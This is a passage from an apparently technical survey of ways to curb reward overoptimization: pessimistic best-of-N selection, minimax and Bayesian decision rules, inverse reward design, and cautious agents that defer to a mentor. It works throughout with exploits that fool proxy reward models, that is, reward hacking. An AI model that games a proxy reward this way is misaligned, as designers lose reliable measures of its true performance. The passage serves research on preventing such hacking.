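On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline in accuracy and raised the peak. The table shows a fall of 1.5 points, although the paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with N.

The penalty has to be fairly strong. In the experiments, its weight ranges from 0, which uses only the reward model's score, to 1, which uses only the penalty. Accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2, 80.2% with 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8. The researchers had the correct answers when they compared these weights, but a designer usually doesn't.

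A more accurate second network isn't necessarily better. Versions that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but their final accuracy was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the simpler versions. The more accurate versions probably predicted the features of unusual answers too well to flag them. Predicting the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features gave a final accuracy of at most 74.9%.

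### When it is better to ignore the reward model

The most surprising results are in the last column of the table, which uses the penalty alone to pick the most familiar answer, regardless of quality. Yet at N = 512 this beat the combined score on two of the three question sets and was less than a point behind on GSM8K, the set the second network was trained on.

On BigBench-Hard, choosing answers by reward score did worse at large N than taking a single answer. The reward model's best accuracy at any N was 17.3%, and because every method returns the same answer at N = 1, the accuracy of a single answer can't be higher than that. Choosing the highest-scoring of 512 answers lowered accuracy to 1.7%, while choosing the most familiar one raised it to 22.1%. Familiarity therefore carried information about correctness, while the reward score favored wrong answers.

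Some of that information was about formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer first out of 1,000, while the combined score ranked it 996th. The answer also lacked the final line that the instructions required. Yu, Wu and Block acknowledge that, on easier problems, the penalty helps partly by filtering out answers in the wrong format. A format check might give some of the same improvement.

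I would compare any method of this kind with a baseline that selects answers by the penalty alone. Li and colleagues ran a similar check in offline reinforcement learning by training on a reward of zero. If selection works just as well without the reward model, the designer should fix or replace the reward model before tuning the penalty. Choosing familiar answers can also improve results only so much, because it can't find an excellent answer that the language model rarely gives. Yu, Wu and Block criticize InferenceTimePessimism for penalizing all unusual answers alike, but their own penalty also measures unfamiliarity rather than error.

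### What the theorem assumes

Yu, Wu and Block also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each answer is a random point from a multidimensional bell curve, and its true reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates. Only a small set of directions affects the true reward. The proxy is exactly right about those, and all of its errors come from the other directions. The second network trains only on answers that don't vary in those other directions, so its prediction error shows how far a new answer extends into them.

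In this setting, the best true reward among N answers grows roughly as √(2 ln N). Caution falls short of that reward by at most a constant, while ordinary best-of-N falls short by a fixed fraction of it. If the proxy's error varies as much as the true reward does, that fraction is 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%.

In this setting, the true reward under ordinary best-of-N never falls, because a fixed share of a growing amount still grows. Gao and colleagues derived the same result for independent, normally distributed errors. The theorem shows that caution can capture more of the available improvement, but it does not cover the rise and fall in true reward that the experiments were designed to prevent.

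The assumption about training data is also hard to satisfy. In the experiments, the second network trained on the language model's own answers, which can include exploits. In the running example, 5,000 answers would contain about 50 exploits. If the second network learned to predict the exploits' features, the penalty on exploits would shrink, much as more labels shrank the exploit's margin in the previous section.

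### Pessimism in place of a KL penalty

A reliable pessimistic score would let developers drop the KL penalty, which discourages unusual answers even when the proxy is right about them. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests this by fine-tuning the reward model to give pessimistic scores. Without a KL penalty, training against this model produced a good policy far from the reference policy, while training against the ordinary reward model was vulnerable to reward hacking. The paper concludes that a KL penalty can be too pessimistic because it excludes good policies that are far from the reference.

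Coste and colleagues' results are a reason to keep a small penalty when the pessimism comes from an ensemble. In their reinforcement learning runs, a penalty weight of 0.01 stopped the remaining overoptimization with no notable loss of performance.

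## Minimax rules: planning for the worst true objective consistent with the proxy

A lower confidence bound reduces each option's score separately. But an objective that rates one option far below its score may have to rate the others close to theirs to fit the evidence. Minimax rules therefore use a set of complete objectives that fit the evidence and judge each policy by its worst result under any of them.

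### Two ways to define the worst result

The *maximin* rule picks the policy whose lowest value across the list is highest. The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions around this idea in the 1940s. *Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, measures how far each policy falls short of the best available policy under each objective, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

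The rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the designer in the running example must choose between a fair answer and a good one, and the proxy may be overrating good answers.

| Answer | Value if the proxy is right | Value if it overrates good answers | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Maximin picks the fair answer, which is worth 0.5 in either case. Minimax regret picks the good answer because its maximum regret is 0.05, compared with 0.3 for the fair answer.

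Maximin would still pick the fair answer if the proxy had only a one-in-a-million chance of overrating good answers. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection in 1975 with an example. You live in New York and have two job offers, a dull, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago that you can only reach by plane. The worst case is a plane crash, so maximin picks the dull job, however safe flying is.

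Minimax regret ignores probabilities too, and adding an option it wouldn't choose can change its choice. Suppose a third answer is worth 0 if the proxy is right and 1 if the proxy overrates good answers. The largest regret is now 0.5 for the fair answer, 0.55 for the good one and 0.8 for the new one, so the rule switches from the good answer to the fair one.

### A limit on mean squared error

Both rules depend on which objectives the designer allows. For example, if the designer allows every objective whose hidden harm averages *k* over the reference policy's answers, the maximin policy is a quantilizer.

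Suppose instead that the designer knows only that the proxy's mean squared error is at most 0.01. The worst objective for a policy sets each answer's value below its proxy score by an amount proportional to its density ratio, and the basic inequality then holds with equality. The policy's lowest possible value is therefore its average proxy score minus √(coverage × 0.01). The policy that maximizes this lowest value is almost the same as the one from the chi-squared penalty with β = 0.032. That policy returns the exploit about 15% of the time, guarantees a value of at least 0.52 and actually earns 0.68.

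Under the worst objective for this policy, the good answer and the exploit are each worth 0.52, the fair answer 0.5 and the poor answer 0.2. No answer is worth more than 0.52 under that objective, so no policy could guarantee more.

If the designer also knew that only the exploit's score was in doubt, and that the exploit was worth either 0 or 1, maximin would always return the good answer and guarantee 0.8. Minimax regret would return the exploit 20% of the time, as calculated earlier. So maximin is the safer rule against exploits in this case.

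### Rewards within an angle of the proxy

Karwowski and colleagues treat every reward function within an angle θ of the proxy as a possible true objective, and these functions form a cone. Their early-stopping rule uses the cone to choose where to stop along a single training run, while their maximin rule uses it to choose among all policies.

Scale every reward function to length 1. Split the policy's occupancy measure into a part along the proxy's direction, with length *a*, and a part at right angles to it, with length *b*. The worst reward function in the cone sits at its edge and leans directly away from the second part, so the policy's lowest return is *a* cos θ − *b* sin θ. Dividing by cos θ doesn't change which policy is best, as long as θ is below 90 degrees, and gives the objective

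*a* − *b* tan θ

At 30 degrees, each unit across the proxy's direction cancels 0.58 units along it. At 60 degrees, it cancels 1.73. The lowest of many linear functions is concave, so any local maximum is also the best policy overall. (The preprint's version of this formula also multiplies tan θ by the proxy's length, which is correct only if that length is 1.)

Like early stopping, this rule fails if θ is too small. With θ set to 30 degrees in the running example, the rule's best policy returns the exploit 64% of the time. Its true average is 0.29, compared with 0.27 for early stopping and 0.375 for the reference policy. Searching every policy barely helps because the true objective is about 91 degrees from the proxy, outside the cone.

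### Rewards with a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, allow the true reward to be any function that has a correlation of *r* with the proxy under the reference policy. They fix the mean and standard deviation of these functions, which doesn't change the best policy.

To find the worst one for a given policy, rescale the proxy and the rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. A correlation of *r* means that each reward is *r* times the proxy plus √(1 − *r*²) times something uncorrelated with the proxy. An imaginary adversary can choose only that last part. Its best choice is to punish whatever the policy does more often than its proxy scores explain:

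worst reward = *r* × proxy − √(1 − *r*²) × surplus

The surplus is what remains of the density ratio after subtracting the part that rises in a straight line with the proxy, rescaled to have standard deviation 1. Write *G* for the policy's proxy gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The lowest possible true gain is then

*r* × *G* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(chi-squared divergence − *G*²)

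This is the cone formula with *r* in place of cos θ and more weight on the states and actions that the reference policy produces often.

The occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues comes from a simpler bound, which penalizes the whole chi-squared divergence. The new formula leaves out *G*², the part of the divergence that comes from favoring actions in proportion to their scores. It gives the exact worst case, while the simpler bound is usually lower. But both are positive for the same policies, those whose density ratio has a correlation of more than √(1 − *r*²) with the proxy. In the running example, *r* is 0.88 and the threshold is 0.47, so the worst case is positive for "always good", which has a correlation of 0.66, but not for "always exploit", which has a correlation of 0.30.

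The max-min policy for the running example returns fair answers 63% of the time, good answers 32% and exploits 4%. Its guaranteed value and its true value are both 0.576, because it has no surplus for the adversary to remove. The occupancy-penalty policy, which returns the exploit 14% of the time, has a lowest value of 0.569 over the same list and a true value of 0.68. The max-min rule therefore gives up about 0.11 in true value to raise the guarantee by 0.007.

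### Results in five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared the two methods using new training runs in the five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used. In the table, the lowest values are in standard deviations above or below the reference policy, whose own lowest value is 0.

| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: occupancy penalty | True reward: max-min | Lowest value: occupancy penalty | Lowest value: max-min |
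|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood sugar (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

In all five environments, max-min training had a higher worst-case value than the occupancy penalty and earned more true reward than the reference policy. The occupancy penalty earned more true reward than max-min training in three of them, but the researchers had tuned the penalty using the true reward, while they tuned the max-min method using only its worst-case value.

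The negative numbers in the last column mean that training fell short of solving the max-min problem. An exact solution can't score below 0, because the designer could always keep the reference policy, which scores 0. None of these policies is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy, so by the method's own criterion the designer should have kept it each time.

Both methods use a second network to estimate the density ratio, which is difficult. When the researchers trained that network more thoroughly, the occupancy penalty's lowest value in the traffic environment improved from −19,600 to −13,500. The correlation also doesn't constrain the true objective for states and actions that the reference policy never produces, so the adversary can make them arbitrarily bad. The table excludes these states and actions, which made up about 0.04% of the occupancy-penalty policy's behavior in the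 traffic environment and none of the max-min policy's.

Results also depended heavily on *r*. In the tomato environment, max-min training beat the reference policy for every *r* tested from 0.2 to 0.6, but its true reward was about 1 or less at 0.1 and from 0.7 upward. The failure at 0.1 is surprising because a low *r* should keep the policy close to the reference policy. This suggests that training was unstable.

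A smaller set of possible objectives gave better guarantees. In the traffic and pandemic environments, Liu, Sun and Zheng also tried assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. Policies trained this way had lowest values of 0.20 and 0.65, so every reward in the set rated them above the reference policy. But the proxy lacked some features of the true reward, and when the researchers used the true reward's features instead, the lowest values dropped to −0.12 and −0.17. The worst-case weights still show a designer which features to check. In the traffic environment, the largest weight was on the distance between cars.

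### An adversary that becomes an imitation loss

In preference training, the designer can let the adversary choose any reward model but charge it for fitting people's comparisons badly. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that this leads to a very simple training method. (The section on Bayesian decision rules describes a related adversary, which pays for changing the weights on several reward models.)

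1. For a given policy, the adversary picks the reward model that minimizes its loss on the comparisons plus η × (the policy's average reward − a baseline policy's average reward − β × KL divergence). The baseline is there because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.
2. The designer looks for the policy that makes this minimum as high as possible.
3. Under certain conditions, the order of the two choices doesn't matter. The designer can find the best policy for each reward model first, and then pick the reward model that minimizes the total.
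4. As in DPO, the reward then equals β ln *w* plus a constant, where *w* is the density ratio. Substituting this turns the bracket in step 1 into −β times the average of ln *w* over the baseline's answers.

The remaining loss is the usual DPO loss plus ηβ times an imitation loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the baseline's answers. In the paper's experiments, the baseline's answers are the ones people preferred in the comparisons.

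Suppose, for example, that there are three answers, A, B and C, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data is one comparison in which A beat B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a policy that splits its answers equally between A and C fits the data perfectly. With the imitation loss added, the trained policy always returns A. Changing DPO's β wouldn't help, because β changes the size of the update from each comparison but not its direction.

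With *N* comparisons, the method's regret against a comparison policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* if the data covers that policy. The theorem sets both η and β in proportion to 1/√*N*, so the weight on the imitation loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*.

Swapping the two choices is valid for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, but a neural network doesn't generally meet the conditions for this. The imitation loss also can't correct the labels, so if people preferred an exploit, it trains the model to copy the exploit. In tests based on two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models, the method outperformed DPO on the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

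### When maximin turns into imitation

Maximin keeps the reference policy whenever no change would raise the worst-case value. This is always so with Carey's unlimited hidden rewards. When the correlation *r* between the proxy and the true objective is known, it happens if no available policy has a density ratio that correlates strongly enough with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng chose *r* = 0.3 for traffic, which requires a correlation of 0.95 between the density ratio and the proxy.

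Minimax regret is less likely than maximin to leave the reference policy unchanged, because keeping that policy also causes regret if the proxy was right. Suppose good answers in the running example are worth either 0.8 or 0, exploits are worthless, and the designer can only mix the reference policy with "always good". The reference policy earns 0.375 in the first case and 0.295 in the second. Maximin keeps it unchanged, while minimax regret uses "always good" 59% of the time, which makes the regret 0.174 in both cases.

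This policy earns only 0.12 if good answers are worthless, so minimax regret doesn't guarantee doing as well as the reference policy, but it does respond to the size of the possible harm. If good answers were worth −20 in the bad case, the share of "always good" would fall to about 2%.

### Regret and unsolvable cases

Maximin can also fail by making every policy look equally good. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was in the top left corner in all but a small share of the training mazes, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese and still get a nearly perfect average score.

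Maximin training selects mazes where the mouse scores lowest. Some of these have walls that cut off the cheese, so every policy scores 0 and the mouse learns nothing. In the experiments, about 80% of the selected mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The resulting policies performed badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

An unsolvable maze causes no regret, because no policy could have done better. Training on the mazes with the highest regret therefore selects those where the mouse runs to the corner and misses cheese it could have reached. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy has zero regret in every maze. Any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum is then within ε of the best possible result in every maze, including those rare in training.

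Ordinary training worked only when the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of mazes, while all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The best of them worked in all three test environments even when only 0.001% of the training cases distinguished the two goals, but it had access to the exact best score for each case. When it had to estimate that score in a harder task with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

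These experiments used the true reward, so the uncertainty was about which situations would arise, not about what the designer wanted. A policy can observe which maze it is in but not which objective is the true one, so uncertainty about the objective makes some regret unavoidable, as with the exploit that may be worth 0 or 1.

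## Bayesian decision rules: averaging over what the true objective might be

A Bayesian designer gives each possible objective a probability, whereas minimax rules treat far-fetched and likely objectives alike. The probabilities start as a *prior*, which expresses the designer's beliefs before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule combines the prior with proxy scores, labels and other evidence to give a *posterior*. The designer then picks the policy with the highest expected true value under the posterior.

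In the running example, suppose the top-scoring answer has probability *p* of being an exploit worth 0, and is otherwise worth 1. Its expected value is 1 − *p*. The good answer is worth 0.8, so the designer should choose the top-scoring answer only if *p* is below 0.2.

Evidence can change which answer the designer should return. Suppose *p* starts at 10%, and an automated check flags 70% of exploits and 20% of genuine answers. If the check flags the top-scoring answer, *p* rises to 28%, and the designer should return the good answer instead. The choice also depends on how harmful an exploit would be. If an exploit were worth −20, the top-scoring answer would be the better choice only for *p* below about 1%.

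A policy's expected true value depends only on the posterior mean of each answer's value. The rule therefore amounts to replacing each proxy score with that mean and then optimizing fully. Uncertainty about an answer affects the choice only if it changes the mean.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a designer has 100 options whose true values come from a standard normal distribution, and estimates each one with independent standard normal noise. The estimates have a variance of 2. The highest estimate averages about 3.55, but the true value of that option averages only 1.77. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest one favors options whose errors happen to be large and positive.

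The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, an effect Smith and Winkler named the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options whose estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If their true values are 1 apart, the overestimate is 0.54 (the 2006 paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error). If they are 3 apart, it is 0.07, because the best option nearly always has the highest estimate.

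The Bayesian remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the prior mean. With normal distributions,

posterior mean = prior mean + reliability × (estimate − prior mean)

where reliability is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the estimates. In the example with 100 options it is one half, so the top estimate shrinks from 3.55 to 1.77, which is what the option is really worth on average.

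Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking here, because every estimate has the same reliability. The designer should still pick the top option, so the curse alone is no reason to stop early.

### When errors differ between options

The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose true values again have mean 0 and variance 1. One option scores 2 with a noise variance of 1, and another scores 3 with a noise variance of 4. Their posterior means are 1 and 0.6, so the designer should pick the option with the lower score.

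Shrinkage lowers the estimates of uncertain options that look better than average and raises the estimates of those that look worse, whereas subtracting a margin for uncertainty lowers both. If the scores were −2 and −3, the posterior means would be −1 and −0.6, and the noisier option would be the better choice.

Often the designer doesn't know which estimates are noisy. *AISC team report* (2023), from a project at AI Safety Camp, works through a case where each option's noise level is random. A very high score is then evidence that the option's estimate is noisy. Expected true value rises with the score at first, but falls back toward the prior mean for extreme scores. A designer who maximizes expected true value will therefore stop at an option with a moderately high score. The same can happen when all the errors come from one heavy-tailed distribution, so equal noise preserves the ranking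 if the noise is normal, but not for every kind of noise.

A Bayesian calculation can also tell a designer when to leave a system alone. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. Most rewrites after the first round made the model worse. If the average rewrite changes accuracy by *m*, which is negative, the posterior mean of the best one is positive only when

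measured gain > −*m* × noise variance ÷ variance of the true effects

assuming normal distributions and independent noise. If rewrites lower accuracy by 2 points on average and the noise variance is four times the variance of the true effects, the designer should reject any measured gain below 8 points.

Hu and Tang estimated the prior from separate pilot runs. For rewrites accepted in the first round using 16 test questions, the measured gain was too high by an average of 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 the model predicted. Predictions for individual tasks were off by several points. Over whole runs, however, a Bayesian acceptance rule did no better than accepting every measured gain. One possible reason is that the loops reused the same questions, while the formula assumes new ones each time. An instruction accepted partly by luck keeps its inflated score on those questions, so later rewrites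 have to beat that score even without the Bayesian rule.

### Why the right posterior needs no stopping rule

If an agent has the right posterior, fully optimizing expected true value is safe in the sense that the option it chooses will be as good as estimated on average, though sometimes worse. The estimate is the posterior mean, which is an option's average true value across all situations with the same evidence. It stays correct on average for the chosen option because the agent's choice depends only on that evidence. Adding a cap, penalty or random choice could not raise the agent's expected true value.

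Stuart Armstrong makes a similar argument against minimax rules in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. If a designer has good reason to think that a minimum over several objectives will work better than an average, that reason is information about the objectives that the designer can include in the average. The designer can then weigh the danger against other gains, whereas using a minimum rules out that tradeoff and may give up an unlimited amount of value for a tiny chance of improving whichever objective is currently lowest.

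A comment on Armstrong's post describes a case that is harder to handle this way. A driver has to choose a route between two places, and an opponent has placed landmines on some of the routes. If the driver can't predict where the mines are but knows that the opponent is trying to hit the vehicle, it is sensible to work out the opponent's best strategy and choose a route at random with suitable probabilities. This means finding the worst distribution of mines, as in a minimax rule.

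### When the prior leaves out the truth

The guarantee depends on the prior, and a prior can fit everything the designer knows about a proxy and still be badly wrong. In the running example, suppose the designer knows the proxy's mean squared error, 0.01, and the mean and variance of the true values. The designer assumes that the true values are normal and that the proxy's error on every answer is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The posterior mean is then 0.72 for the good answer and 0.88 for the exploit, each with a standard deviation of 0.09. The rule picks the exploit, whose true value of 0 is almost ten standard deviations below the estimate.

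More labels might not help, because a sample with no exploits would make the proxy look even more accurate than expected. Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of anything to which the prior assigns zero probability.

Even a prior that allows for exploits may leave the choice to guesswork. Suppose the designer assumes that the proxy is exactly right 99% of the time and 1 point too high otherwise, which also gives a mean squared error of 0.01. An answer that scores 1 is then either perfect and scored correctly or worthless and scored too high. The rule picks it if perfect answers are more than about 4% as common as worthless ones. A designer with no labels for top-scoring answers has little evidence about that ratio.

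Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on large-scale online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian estimates may depend especially heavily on the prior when experimenters use the same data to select a treatment and to measure its effect.

Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that averaging over imperfect objectives produces another imperfect objective, which may withstand more optimization but can still fail. The usual Bayesian guarantees assume *realizability*, that at least one of the hypotheses is exactly true. People's preferences may not match any objective the designer considers, or any single objective at all.

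Including the true objective isn't enough either. Suppose ten objectives are equally probable, and a plan raises nine of them by 1 point each but lowers the tenth by 8. The average rises by 0.1, so the rule adopts the plan, even though the tenth objective may be the true one. Demski notes that, without further assumptions, an objective is guaranteed to influence the result only if its weight is more than one half. In practice, plausible objectives usually overlap, because they must all fit the same evidence. One reply to the post adds that the damage will be limited if the true objective falls steeply when something essential is lost and the designer includes that fact in the model.

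*AISC team report* points out that an agent with an approximate posterior is still maximizing a proxy, because the expected value it calculates only approximates the ideal one. The team doubts that adding beliefs about the posterior's errors would help, since the posterior should already contain everything the agent knows.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward function with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this fact to build a posterior. Their robot treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one:

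1. For each possible true reward, the robot works out how well the stated reward would have worked in the training environment.
2. It assumes that designers are more likely to write rewards that work well there. The probability of writing a given reward grows exponentially with the true reward that the resulting behavior earns in training.
3. It applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior over true rewards.

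The third step is difficult because the robot has to compare the stated reward with every other reward the designer might have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. One of the paper's approximations treats the robot's best behavior in training as a set of expert demonstrations. The number of assumed demonstrations increases with the robot's trust in the designer.

In the main example, a designer trains a robot on maps of dirt and grass and rewards it for reaching a target quickly while avoiding grass. The test maps also contain lava. A true reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behavior in training. The stated reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the posterior over lava's reward stays as wide as the prior.

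This uncertainty doesn't protect a robot that maximizes expected reward. If the prior is symmetric around zero, lava has an expected reward of zero, and the robot will cross it whenever that is the shortest route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk aversion. Their robot draws a sample of rewards from the posterior and picks the route with the best worst-case result across the sample. Taking the worst case at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, because it doesn't require a single sampled reward to be bad for every kind of terrain.

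Finding the worst case also requires a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward function can change which function gives the lowest reward, even though it doesn't change which route is best on average. In the paper's preliminary tests, the robot's typical behavior in training worked best as the reference point.

The robot avoided lava in simple tests. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched in training differed on lava, which one classified as a target and the other as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors identified. It also avoided lava when it had only 50-dimensional raw measurements and no lava detector. It did worse when the designer based the stated reward on a classifier that labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The labels aren't a weighted sum of the raw measurements, so it was harder for the robot to find a reward over those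 measurements that matched the training behavior.

Risk aversion makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. If the prior treated unfamiliar terrain as more often dangerous than valuable, the robot would avoid lava without a separate worst-case rule and could weigh the danger against the length of a detour. The paper suggests that asking the designer about uncertain cases will be important. The method also fails if no reward in the prior comes close to the true one. For example, if the robot describes terrain by its color values, a weighted sum of those values probably can't represent what the designer wants.

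### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a posterior with a worst-case rule and a human or other trusted mentor. Their agent is uncertain about how the world works, including which actions lead to reward. At each step:

1. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a chosen share of the total, such as 95%.
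2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and estimates how much reward the mentor would earn. If this beats its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero, it lets the mentor act.

Over time, the agent's policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, and one yields twice the reward, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

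The main safety result is that, for any event that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if nobody has described the event to the agent. The proof uses a twin of the true model that makes identical predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two models, so the twin's probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If the agent considers models covering a large enough share of the posterior, the twin remains among them. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

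Cohen and colleagues later used a similar twin to show how a KL penalty toward an imitator can fail. In their case, a theory that the data couldn't rule out allowed the agent to do something new, whereas here such a theory is a reason for the agent not to.

The probability that the agent causes the event is at most

share of the posterior left out ÷ (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the true model's prior probability and *c* is the twin's probability as a fraction of *w*. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.1, keeping the risk under 1% means leaving out no more than 0.001% of the posterior. Letting the mentor act for a while at the start can raise *w* and relax this requirement.

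In the running example, an agent that plans for the worst case among models covering the most probable 95% of its posterior returns the top-scoring answer only if *p* is below 0.05, compared with 0.2 for plain expected value. But the 0.05 threshold doesn't depend on how bad an exploit is. If an exploit were worth −20 and *p* were 3%, the agent would ignore the exploit and return an answer with an expected value of 0.37 instead of the good answer at 0.8. The worst-case rule can therefore be less cautious than plain expected value.

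The safety result covers good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent would also avoid being the first to do something wonderful. The result also requires the true world to be among the agent's models. Nobody can run the agent except with very simple sets of models.

### Uncertain rewards under a KL penalty

Suppose a language-model developer has a posterior over the reward *r* of each answer, with mean μ and variance σ², and trains with a KL penalty of weight β. The developer needs a single number for each answer. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive two candidates for this number, one above the mean and one below it.

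Plain Bayesian averaging amounts to optimizing the posterior mean reward μ under the same KL penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on the true reward *r*, so averaging the penalized objective over the posterior just replaces *r* with μ, and the posterior variance has no effect.

The higher number comes from treating training as inference. Imagine that each answer "succeeds" with probability e^(*r*/β), after shifting rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. If *r* is uncertain, the probability of success is the average of e^(*r*/β). Applying Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and success as the evidence, makes each answer's density ratio proportional to that average. A KL-penalized policy has density ratios proportional to e^(score/β), so the equivalent score is

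β × ln(average of e^(*r*/β))

For a normal distribution, the average of e^(*r*/β) is e^(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the score is μ + σ²/(2β).

The lower number comes from an adversary who can replace the posterior with another distribution of rewards but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by e^(−*r*/β), which makes low rewards more likely. For a normal distribution, this lowers the mean by σ²/β at a cost of σ²/(2β). The total is μ − σ²/(2β), and the general formula is

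−β × ln(average of e^(−*r*/β))

The signs differ because the first calculation assumes that the answer succeeded, which is evidence that its reward was high. This calculation gives the same result as replacing the adversary with a helper who raises the reward subject to the same penalty. Hahami and colleagues call the higher score Bayesian-optimal under this definition of success. But a developer who only wants high expected reward has no reason to define success that way, and shouldn't add a bonus for uncertainty.

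The lower score includes the three ensemble rules from the section on reward models as special cases:

- **Mean.** As β grows, changing the distribution becomes too expensive for the adversary, and the score approaches μ.
- **Minimum.** As β approaches zero, changes become almost free, and the score approaches the lowest reward that any model in the ensemble gives.
- **Mean minus λ times the variance.** This is exact for a normal distribution, with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, it keeps the first two terms of a series and drops the rest.

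The table applies these formulas to the earlier ensemble example, where four reward models score the exploit at 1.0 and one scores it at 0.3, for a mean of 0.86.

| β | Inference score | Adversary score | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The adversary score falls below the good answer's 0.8 once β is less than about 0.77, while the inference score never does. In the last row, the variance rule gives a score below the lowest of the five models' scores, and no weighted average of those scores could be that low. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because five models are too few to estimate the terms after the variance, and even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

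They also suggest using the same β for the KL penalty and the adversary, so the developer has no λ to tune. They acknowledge that the two could differ, since one limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy and the other reflects distrust of the posterior. With the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used alongside their ensembles, a shared β would set λ to 50, and the variance rule would give the exploit a score of about −3.

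## Stopping Bayesian optimization, where the true objective can be measured at a cost

If a lab could measure the answers in the running example, it would measure the exploit first, because its surrogate rates the exploit highest, and learn that it is worth 0. The next measurement would show that the good answer is worth 0.8. If each measurement costs 0.05, the lab would lose 0.05 because of the surrogate's mistake, whereas an optimizer that simply trusted the proxy would lose 0.8.

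In Bayesian optimization, unlike design from a fixed dataset, each new measurement corrects the surrogate near the design that was tested. This works well for overestimates because high predictions lead the search to test those designs. An underestimate can keep the search away from the best design, and then the lab may never discover the mistake. The lab has to rely on the surrogate's predictions about untested designs to decide when another measurement is no longer worth its cost.

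### The search loop

The surrogate is usually a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A mean function gives the expected value at each point before any measurements, and a *kernel* gives the covariance between the values at any two points. With one common kernel, the correlation between the values at two points is exp(−distance² / (2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the *length scale*. When ℓ is large, the function changes slowly, so one measurement is informative about a wide area.

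Suppose the mean is 0, the variance is 1, and the lab measures a value of 2 without noise. At a point whose correlation with the measured one is ρ, the surrogate predicts 2ρ with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). Three units away, a surrogate with ℓ = 1 predicts 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the measurement has barely changed its prediction there. A surrogate with ℓ = 3 predicts 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8.

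With many noisy measurements **y**, the formulas are

- prediction = **k**ᵀ(**K** + *s*²**I**)⁻¹**y**
- variance = prior variance − **k**ᵀ(**K** + *s*²**I**)⁻¹**k**

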